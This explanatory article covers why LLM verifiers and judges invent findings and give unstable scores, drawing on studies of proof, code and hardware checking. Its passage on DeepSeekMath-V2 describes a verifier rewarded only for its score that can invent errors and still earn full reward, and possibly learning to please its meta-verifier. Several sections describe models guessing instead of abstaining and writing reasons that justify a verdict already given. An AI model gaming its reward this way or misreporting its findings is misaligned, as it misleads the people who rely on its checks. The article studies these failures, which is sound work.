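# Why LLM verifiers hallucinate and give unstable scores, and how tools and databases can ground them

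## What is an LLM verifier, and what can go wrong with its verdict?

A large language model (LLM) is a system, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text piece by piece. An LLM judge is a language model asked to score, rank or criticise a piece of output, such as an essay, a computer program or a mathematical proof. The output usually comes from another language model. A verifier is an LLM judge with the narrower task of deciding whether an answer, a claim or an action is correct. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between a judge, which forms an overall opinion, and a verifier, which confirms that something is true or correct and so has to check in more detail. Most researchers write "judge" for both.

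Developers began using language models as graders because human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic metrics, which compare a text with a reference text by rule, are cheap but handle open-ended writing poorly. A language model can quickly follow written grading instructions on almost any material. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) reports that developers came to use these verdicts to compare models, reward them in training and filter synthetic training data.

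Some benchmark scores now depend on such verdicts. An "Equality Checker LLM" marks the free-form answers to HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Verifiers also choose among several attempts at one task. Kwok and colleagues calculate that always picking the right attempt from those already on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks for AI agents, would solve 98.9% of the tasks. A verifier's score can also serve as the reward in training, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Safety testing uses judges too. In Petri, a set of alignment tests that Anthropic has run on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, one model stages the scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

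### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

A judge can score a single answer (pointwise scoring) or pick the better of two (pairwise comparison). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has sample prompts for both. The pointwise prompt asks for a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10. Another variant gives the judge a known correct answer (a reference answer) to compare against, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

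Pairwise comparison is the usual way to collect preferences, but it doesn't show whether an answer is correct, since the better of two answers may still be wrong. Grading and training rewards often need an absolute score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that when a judge scores a student's solution against a reference answer, its handling of missing steps and partial credit matters more.

The two formats do not always agree, even for the same judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers had judges score each of two answers twice, averaged the scores, and checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. Mismatches were widespread, though less so for leading models, likely because judges lack a well-calibrated scale when they see one answer alone. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that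 on a 1–10 scale, the answers people preferred nearly always scored high, often above 8, and the answers they rejected scored only slightly lower. When the gap is this small, a one-point change in a score can reverse a ranking.

Most serious uses therefore add a rubric, a written statement of what earns each score. Shao and colleagues use a rubric with three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses a finer rubric that gives 90 of its 100 points to the steps of the traditional German legal opinion. It also gives the judge a reference solution.

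### Verdicts and findings

The verdict is the verifier's final score, label or preference. A finding is a specific error, fact or piece of evidence that the verifier reports to support its verdict. For example, the verifier in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) writes a "bug report" on each proof, in which it explains each issue and classifies it as a critical error or a justification gap. Some judges report no findings. One prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) requires the judge to output only an integer from 0 to 9, so a reader cannot see what the score is based on.

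A finding that is false, or that has no support in the material or the world, is a verifier hallucination. It can sit behind a perfectly good verdict. Shao and colleagues ran into this when they first trained their verifier on the scores of human experts. The reward for a score was

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

so a verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof worth 0.5 collected the full reward, even if every error it listed was invented. Their remedy was a second model, a meta-verifier, that checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. Once its rating entered the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of the scores did not change. The meta-verifier itself supplied those quality ratings, so the size of the gain deserves some caution. But the flat accuracy is informative: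 nobody could have learned from the scores alone that the findings were poor.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as verifiers on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already marked. It scored each model twice, once on the verdict alone and once on the verdict and the reasons for it. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 points. Not all of this drop is hallucination, since an incomplete explanation or an error placed at the wrong step also lowers the score.

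### What the verifier has to go on

You and colleagues write the basic arrangement as a formula:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being judged, C is the context given with it (the question, the rubric, and perhaps a reference answer or some worked examples), and J is the judge. The formula has no other inputs, so the verifier can use only x, C and what J learned in training.

For many tasks, x and C are enough. For example, a verifier can find a gap in a short argument by reading it. But x and C are not enough when the deciding fact is elsewhere. If x is a medical summary that recommends a certain dose and C does not include the current prescribing information, the verifier has to rely on memory, which may be outdated or wrong. If x is an agent's log that ends with "all tests pass", the verifier can read the log but cannot see the state of the files. You et al. also point out that a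 judge confined to x and C falls back on its prior beliefs and may mark down a valid approach because it is unfamiliar.

Grounding means basing the verdict on evidence obtained from outside the model during the check. A grounded verifier can query a search engine or a database, run a program, or inspect the environment in which an agent worked, while an ungrounded one is limited to J(x, C).

### Why one run is only one draw

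The formula is misleading in one respect, because a mathematical function always returns the same value for the same input and a language model may not. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. If *z* is the model's raw score for a token and *T* is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), so a lower *T* concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At zero, the software picks the most likely token instead of drawing at random. Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one different word early in an analysis can lead to a different finding and then to a different score.

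A verifier's verdict is one draw from a distribution of possible verdicts. Many researchers fix the random seed or set the temperature to zero and treat the repeatable result as reliable. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call this "fixed randomness" and argue that the result is still a single draw, which may be unrepresentative.

A verifier reads a correct solution to a physics problem and scores it 9 out of 10. Run again with the same prompt and settings, it wrongly reports a dropped minus sign in the third line and gives a 4. The false report is a verifier hallucination, and the changed score is an example of score instability, which means that the same verifier gives different verdicts on the same input with the same settings. Here the hallucination caused the instability, but either can occur alone. A verifier might invent the same missing sign on every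 run and always give a 4. Or it might list the same genuine flaws in a flawed solution each time but weigh them differently, and so give different scores.

### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

The term "self-consistency" causes real confusion in this literature, because it names both a method for improving answers and a measurement of judges.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model work through the same question many times at a temperature above zero and kept the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school maths problems. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on a final answer more than mistaken ones do. The method needs answers that a program can count, such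 as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and samples that sometimes disagree, since a vote among identical answers changes nothing.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) has the same judge score each answer three times and defines self-consistency as the share of answers that get three identical scores. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) use a better name for this property, "self-reliability", and distinguish it from agreement between different raters.

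Both ideas apply when someone runs a verifier several times on one input and combines the verdicts by a vote or an average. "Repeated sampling" is a clearer name for this.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how well repeated verdicts agree with each other, while validity is how well verdicts agree with the truth, or with expert judgment where the truth is hard to establish. Tiwari's title uses "reliability" for something closer to validity, but the experiment measures the two separately. Two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. They gave identical scores on all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively. Their correlations with the average score of nine human graders were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be perfect. The humans' scores correlated at 0.967 with one another on average, so disagreement among them doesn't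 explain the low correlations. Llama-3-8B also scored the answers too high, by 23 points on average. All the answers came from a very weak 124-million-parameter model, so the exact figures are little guide to how a current judge would score good answers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable and useless. They tested seven judges on scientific claims, using some edits that changed only the wording or format and others that changed the claim itself, for example by widening "in this basin" to "in all basins". When the judges were set to keep their verdict under about 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Steadiness under rewording differs slightly from steadiness on an identical input, but neither shows that a judge will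 notice when a claim has changed.

Poor reliability limits a verifier's validity. If a verifier accepts an answer on seven runs out of ten and rejects it on three, a single run can be right at most 70% of the time on that answer. A verifier that gives the same verdict on every run can still be wrong. Rerunning a verifier is easy and needs no answer key, which probably explains some of its appeal as a check. But Zhu (2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that agreement across repeated samples of one prompt measures only the noise in generation. Measuring how often a verifier wrongly accepts or rejects answers requires items with known correct labels.

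### False alarms and missed errors

A verifier can make two kinds of error when it judges correctness. A false alarm occurs when it rejects something correct, and a missed error occurs when it accepts something incorrect. Researchers often report the complements of these error rates. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) define the true positive rate as the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response, and the true negative rate as the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The false alarm rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, and the missed error rate is 1 minus the true negative rate.

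The phrase "false positive" is best avoided because papers use it with opposite meanings. For Kong and colleagues, it means an invalid proof that the verifier accepted. In a prompt from *ScalePRM* (2025), a work on training verifiers for step-by-step reasoning, it means a correct step that the verifier marked as incorrect.

The balance between the two errors varies a great deal between models. These rates follow from the bare verdicts that Kong and colleagues collected from models current in mid-2026:

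| Model | False alarms (valid proofs rejected) | Missed errors (invalid proofs accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

A single accuracy figure would hide this, and it would also depend on the share of valid proofs in the test set. If 90% of the proofs are valid, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Zhu found a similar imbalance on an easier task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. It was wrong on only 4.72% of the points overall, but it marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and only 0.1% of the present points as missing.

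A verifier can raise a false alarm without inventing an error. Kong and colleagues sorted 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 had rejected a valid proof and attributed 94 to excessive strictness. The model had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious faults, so what it flagged was often present in the proof but did not matter.

Whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm depends on how the verifier is used. In training, a missed error rewards a model for a bad proof, and a false alarm penalises it for a good one. When a verifier picks one answer from many, a false alarm may do no harm if another correct answer passes, but a missed error can give the user a wrong answer. In a safety evaluation, a missed error leaves misbehaviour in a transcript unreported.

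## Why does a verifier report errors or facts that do not exist?

Researchers have identified several causes of verifier hallucination, with uneven evidence. Experiments show fairly clearly that a model judges badly when it does not know the answer itself. Some direct evidence also shows that a training reward based only on the score allows a verifier to invent findings. A well-known theorem about false statements by language models applies only loosely to verifiers. A verifier that looks harder for errors also invents more of them, though part of that increase is simple arithmetic.

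A verifier may misdescribe the text in front of it, for example by reporting that a minus sign is missing when it is there. It may also get a fact about the world wrong, such as the maximum dose of a drug. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for these errors, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Missing knowledge can explain the wrong dose but not the minus sign, because the verifier had everything it needed on the page. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

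Similar errors occur when models check code. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini models whether a short loop could read past the end of a string. It could, because the loop read each character before checking the position. On several runs the model treated the position check as coming first and declared the loop safe, while on other runs it described the order correctly. Scores also become unstable when a model invents a finding on some runs but not others.

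### Judging without knowing the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can grade answers to questions that it cannot answer itself, and compares such a judge to a student who marks an exam without the answer key. Six models from 2024 answered 200 questions: 40 maths and reasoning questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench and 160 new questions on business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses using a correct solution, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. Since each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could compare its verdicts on questions it had got right with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong.

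They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the results for the two strongest judges when they had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| Judge | Reference answer given | Kappa where the judge had answered correctly | Kappa where the judge had answered wrongly |
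|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own answer | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human-written | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Human-written references raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.28 to 0.80 on the questions it gets wrong, so most of the trouble came from not having the answer rather than from the questions being harder to grade. Some of that gain probably came from the judge having an easier task, because with a reference it only has to compare two texts. The judge's own wrong answer did not help and may have done harm, although the margins of error on those figures are wide.

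A reference mainly needs to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had confirmed them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references, which mostly led judges to reject correct responses that disagreed with them. A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. When grading single answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own.

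Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references they took from MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 made a sign error while calculating the area of a triangle, got zero instead of the correct answer, 3, and concluded that the three points lay on a line and formed no triangle. A judge that repeats this claim reports a false fact that it copied from its context rather than invented.

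This experiment is good evidence about verdicts, but it did not examine findings. A judge that does not know the answer may also invent findings, since it still has to write something to justify its verdict, but this is an inference. The judges are also two generations old, and current models could answer many more of these questions. The result should still apply to questions that a current model cannot answer, which are often the ones where people most want a verifier.

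More direct evidence comes from software security. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), two security experts read the explanations that four models gave when looking for "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The test had 64 pairs of functions, each with one vulnerable and one patched function. Sonnet 5 supported 44% of its responses with outside knowledge, such as an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge, but between 19% and 34% of each model's responses rested on claims that the supplied code could not confirm. In one case, Sonnet 5 judged a function safe because, it wrote, the operating system always calls that function with valid input, which may well be true but was not shown in the code excerpt.

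Giving a verifier the missing fact does not always prevent the error. Sistla and colleagues gave a code-reading agent two snippets that differed in one test, where the first called `has_value()` and the second called `IsEmpty()`. The agent assumed from "common C++ programming patterns" that the functions were exact opposites, and wrongly concluded that the snippets did the same thing. It made the same mistake even when it had both definitions. This single example does not show how often such errors happen.

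A verifier may guess instead of saying that it does not know, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way developers test models. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing gives a higher expected score whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A search engine does not remove this incentive, because guessing still gives a higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

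Many verifiers have no way to abstain, and having one may not be enough. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models review 228 small modules written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Half the modules were faulty, and the models could answer "correct", "buggy" or "abstain". The published error counts imply at most one abstention in 2,736 reviews, even though GPT-4.1, for example, wrongly rejected 59% of the correct modules.

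### The error floor

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some language models must produce false statements at a certain minimum rate. The theorem concerns base models, which have learned the statistics of a large body of text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. It links the task of writing true statements to the task of telling them from false ones.

In its simplest form, the set-up is a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid (in the set *V*) or an error (in the set *E*). The training data contain only valid texts. The base model's error rate, err, is the probability that it writes something in *E*. The model can also serve as a classifier. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The test for this classifier is half valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and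 half errors, drawn evenly from *E*. If err_c is the share of the test that it gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 · err_c − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when possible errors far outnumber valid texts. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it labels valid and those texts' share of the training data. In a base model, δ should be small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the training data better.

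Half of the test texts are valid and half are errors, so 2 · err_c is the fraction of errors that the classifier accepts plus the fraction of valid texts that it rejects.

- Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|*E*|, so the fraction of errors accepted is no more than the total probability that the model gives to them.
- The fraction of valid text rejected is within δ of the total probability that the model gives to everything it rejects. Part of that probability falls on rejected errors. The rest falls on rejected valid texts, and it comes to at most |*V*|/|*E*| because each of those texts has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less.

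Adding the two parts gives the model's total probability of writing an error, plus |*V*|/|*E*| and δ.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, 364 of them wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It is wrong on half the test, which makes the bound on the model's error rate 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true error rate is 364/365, almost the same. A related result for arbitrary facts such as birthdays implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

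The inequality derives a minimum error rate for writing from the difficulty of classification, so it does not show that verifiers must hallucinate too, or set a minimum rate of wrong verdicts. It is even mildly encouraging, because it implies that a well-calibrated model that seldom writes falsehoods must also be a good classifier, though only in a narrow sense. The classifier is a threshold on the model's own probabilities, whereas a verifier writes an analysis in response to a prompt. The errors in the test are also drawn at random from all plausible errors, while a working verifier mostly reads mistakes to which another language model assigned high probability.

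For a yes-or-no verdict, the inequality is uninformative in any case, because there is one right answer and one wrong one, so |*V*|/|*E*| equals 1. Kalai and colleagues also prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions: with two options, a model is wrong at least as often as the best classifier that anyone could build from models of its type. This comes close to restating that a verdict is a classification, but their example shows how missing context causes errors. An old kind of model predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", its input no longer includes the "She" or "He" that began the sentence, so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong half the time. A verifier whose context lacks the deciding fact is in much the same position.

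The theorem applies more naturally to findings, which the verifier writes as text. If a model cannot tell a true claim about an obscure theorem from a false one, it will probably write false ones. But verifiers have had further training, which often makes a model less well calibrated, and the theorem's minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a program with a fixed set of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The proof is sound, but it applies to verifiers only by analogy, and it can't be used to estimate how often a verifier will invent an error.

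### Rewarding the score but not the findings

At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 for matching mathematicians' scores, not for the errors it reported. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, used a model to write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The reward was 1 minus the gap between the verifier's score and the mathematicians' score, multiplied by a format check that only looked for a set phrase and a score in the right place.

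Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gives it 0. One verifier misses this error, wrongly reports a missing base case, and gives the proof 0, so it earns the full reward of 1. Another verifier finds the error but treats it as minor and gives the proof 0.5, so it earns only 0.5. An invented error can earn more than a real one only when the proof is flawed, because the full reward on a perfect proof requires a score of 1, which means reporting no errors.

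The reward may also encourage a verifier to invent errors. When the score is uncertain, the verifier maximises its expected reward by giving the median of its probability distribution over scores. With three possible scores, 0, 0.5 and 1, the median is 0.5 unless either 0 or 1 has a probability above one half. The rubric reserves 0.5 for proofs with minor errors or omitted details, so the reward can favour reporting such a flaw even when the verifier has found none. This follows from the reward formula, but Shao and colleagues did not test for it.

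To train the meta-verifier, their remedy for invented errors, they had mathematicians rate a set of the verifier's analyses at 0, 0.5 or 1. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and its output became a third factor in the reward:

reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the findings

Because the factors multiply, an analysis that the meta-verifier rates 0 earns nothing, however accurate the score.

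This is the closest thing to a controlled test of any cause discussed here, because the researchers changed the reward and the findings improved. However, the rise in quality from 0.85 to 0.96 was measured by the meta-verifier, whose ratings were also the training target, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce what the meta-verifier rates highly. The average of 0.85 under the old reward also suggests that most analyses were already reasonable, and Shao and colleagues do not report how many contained invented errors.

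They later used the same idea to label new proofs without human experts:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports a problem goes through *m* meta-verifications, and it counts as confirmed if most of them agree with it.
3. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that at least *k* of the analyses with that score are confirmed.
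4. If no reported problem holds up, the proof receives 1. The remaining proofs go to a human expert or out of the training set.

When *k* is above 1, a single invented error is not enough to fail a proof, but a real error that only one analysis catches may not count either. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, though they give no figure. The risk is that the same model both reports and confirms errors, so a mistake it makes consistently could pass every confirmation.

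### Looking harder for errors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each critique caught the inserted bug and whether it contained nitpicks or problems that did not exist.

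CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the paid human reviewers did, but it also invented far more. The two tendencies went together across models: those that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. The researchers could move along this trade-off without retraining the model. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

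predicted human rating + λ × number of problems highlighted

where raising λ favours longer lists. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes this as a way to set how aggressively the system looks for problems. Longer lists caught more real bugs and contained more spurious ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than the model alone. They often deleted its comments, and the result had fewer invented bugs with a similar number of real ones.

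Critiques that list more problems are more likely to include a false one, partly because each added claim is another chance for error. If each reported problem has a 10% chance of being false and the mistakes are independent, a critique with one problem has a 10% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). So the CriticGPT results show that asking for more findings produces more false ones, but they don't show that it makes each finding less reliable.

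They also come from code with known bugs, where a critic that looks hard can find real ones. In correct code, every reported bug is false. Mahmud tested twelve current models on 114 pairs of modules, each pair written to the same specification, with one module correct and one faulty. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faulty ones only 59 times. Some rejections misapplied the rules of Verilog. Others cited requirements that were not in the specification, for example about timing or how the circuit resets.

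The prompt did not ask for a list of bugs, so these models over-rejected without explicit pressure to find any. But over-rejection is far from universal. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.3% and GPT-5.4 28.9%. In Kong and colleagues' proof-checking tests, several models did the opposite and accepted most of the invalid proofs.

Whether a verifier writes its verdict or its reason first can also affect its accuracy. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict first, so the written reason could not affect it. In 15 cases, a model gave a verdict and then wrote reasoning that supported the opposite one. Gemma 4, for example, marked a module correct and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function. Putting the reason first raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step,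 but still after the verdict, made their answers three times longer and slightly less accurate. Models that already reason at length before they answer changed little. Much of the weaker models' stated reasoning therefore seems to have justified a verdict they had already given.

Reasoning before judging doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied judges that read arguments between two other models, and found that judges who rejected correct answers had usually done plenty of work first. On one set of puzzles that require inferring a rule, they typically derived a slightly wrong rule and then used it to reject the right answer.

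### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

An invented finding can lead to a correct verdict. Hu and colleagues give an example in which a program removes an entry from a cache, releases the entry's memory, and then tries to write the entry's name to a log, which is a use-after-free bug. A model correctly reported this type of bug but put it in the wrong place. It had relied on an outdated comment in the code, which suggested that an earlier function released the memory. That function only removed the entry from an index. A benchmark that records only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" would count the model's answer as a success, but a programmer who trusted the explanation would fix the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

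Accuracy scores hide such cases because a verifier can call faulty code faulty for the wrong reason and still get the label right. Even a verifier that rejects everything will catch every bug. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the four models chose the right label 46% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but they identified the correct type of vulnerability in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. GPT-5.5 called both the vulnerable and the patched version vulnerable in 44% of the pairs. Each of those pairs counts as one correct verdict, although the model did not distinguish the two versions.

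Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Hu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims, and they found reasoning flaws as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. Their breakdown by model suggests that 60% is high for three of the four models, so the figure is better treated as a rough estimate than as a rate that holds for each model.

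Mahmud found a much lower error rate. About 94% of the explanations behind all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts named the real defect. Two models checked each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and a person reviewed every one they had marked as false. Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from differences in their tests. Mahmud checked only whether the explanation identified the defect, while Hu and colleagues counted any unsupported claim. The hardware reviewers also had a full specification, whereas the security models saw excerpts that called functions they could not read.

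The average of 94% also hides some weak reviewers. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of all the faulty modules. Its detection rate is mediocre, and even that overstates how useful it is to an engineer who needs to know what to repair.

A second language model may not notice the problem. When Hu and colleagues had a judge read the explanation of the cache bug, the same outdated comment misled the judge too. They had more success when the model filled in a structured record instead of writing free prose. The record lists each point at which the program allocates, releases or uses memory, and ordinary software can check most of the entries against the source code. By their count, this method caught 87% of the reasoning errors that a judge reading free-form explanations had missed.

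## Why does the same answer get different scores on different runs?

Each run samples one verdict from a distribution of possible verdicts, so the same answer can get different scores. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the verifier's output can still differ between runs on a shared server.

### The distribution behind a score

Suppose a verifier has to give a score from 1 to 10 straight after reading an answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible score, perhaps 0.3 to a 7, 0.5 to an 8 and 0.2 to a 9. The software normally prints one of these and discards the rest. Kwok and colleagues keep the probabilities and compute the expected score:

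expected score = Σ (probability of each score × its value)

In this example, the expected score is 7.9. It stays the same across runs as long as the probabilities don't change, while a single draw can give 7, 8 or 9.

When the verifier writes an analysis first, the probabilities at the end depend on what it wrote. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a scale from 1 to 9. The distribution had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points when the judge gave only a score, and about 0.3 points when it explained itself first. Their interpretation is that the model commits itself to one line of reasoning. They generated only one explanation per answer, however, so the smaller figure leaves out how far the score would have moved under a different explanation. The full variance has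 two parts:

variance of the score = average variance after a given analysis + variance of the mean score between analyses

Written reasoning can shrink the first part and enlarge the second, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) offers some evidence that it does. GPT-4.1 compared the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, and Yorke reran each set-up unchanged. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of the outcomes changed on a rerun, depending on the set-up, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a label. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because some of the label-only prompts also dropped other instructions, and the label-only judge called far more ties. The results also don't show that the steadier verdicts were more accurate.

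### How two runs come apart

Consider again the correct physics solution in which a verifier sometimes reports a missing minus sign. With invented probabilities, two runs might go like this:

1. Both runs begin with the same words and approve the first two lines.
2. At the third line, the next word is "correctly" with probability 0.7 and "omits" with probability 0.3. The first run draws "correctly" and the second draws "omits".
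3. After "omits", a likely continuation names something missing, and a minus sign is a plausible candidate even though it is on the page.
4. The second run treats the error as established. It marks the later lines as wrong because they follow from the third.
5. When the verifier reaches the score, nearly all the probability is near 9 in the first run and near 4 in the second.

Each of these runs, seen alone, shows a confident verdict with a reason behind it. The uncertainty at the third line is no longer visible in the final score. An early difference doesn't always change the verdict, since a model that reasons at length may go back and find the minus sign.

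### Invention and variance in numbers

Suppose a solution deserves a 9, but on 30% of runs the verifier hallucinates a fatal flaw and gives it a 4. It gives a 9 on the other runs.

mean = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5

variance = 0.3 × (4 − 7.5)² + 0.7 × (9 − 7.5)² = 5.25

The standard deviation is the square root of 5.25, or about 2.3 points. No run ever gives the mean score of 7.5. If *p* is the probability of inventing the flaw, two runs disagree when the first invents it and the second does not, or the other way round:

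chance of disagreement = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.3 this is 42%. The table shows what happens at other values.

| Chance of inventing the flaw | Mean score | Standard deviation | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 30% | 7.5 | 2.3 | 42% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 70% | 5.5 | 2.3 | 42% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |

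A verifier that invents the flaw on every run always scores 5 points too low, so its scores have zero variance. Reruns can't distinguish it from a verifier that never invents anything. As the probability *p* of inventing the flaw rises from 50% to 100%, the variance falls, but the expected squared error, 25*p*, keeps rising.

Real judges can come close to the bottom row, though not necessarily because they invent flaws. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below the human graders on average, but its scores were reproducible enough that a single run met the study's standard for reliability.

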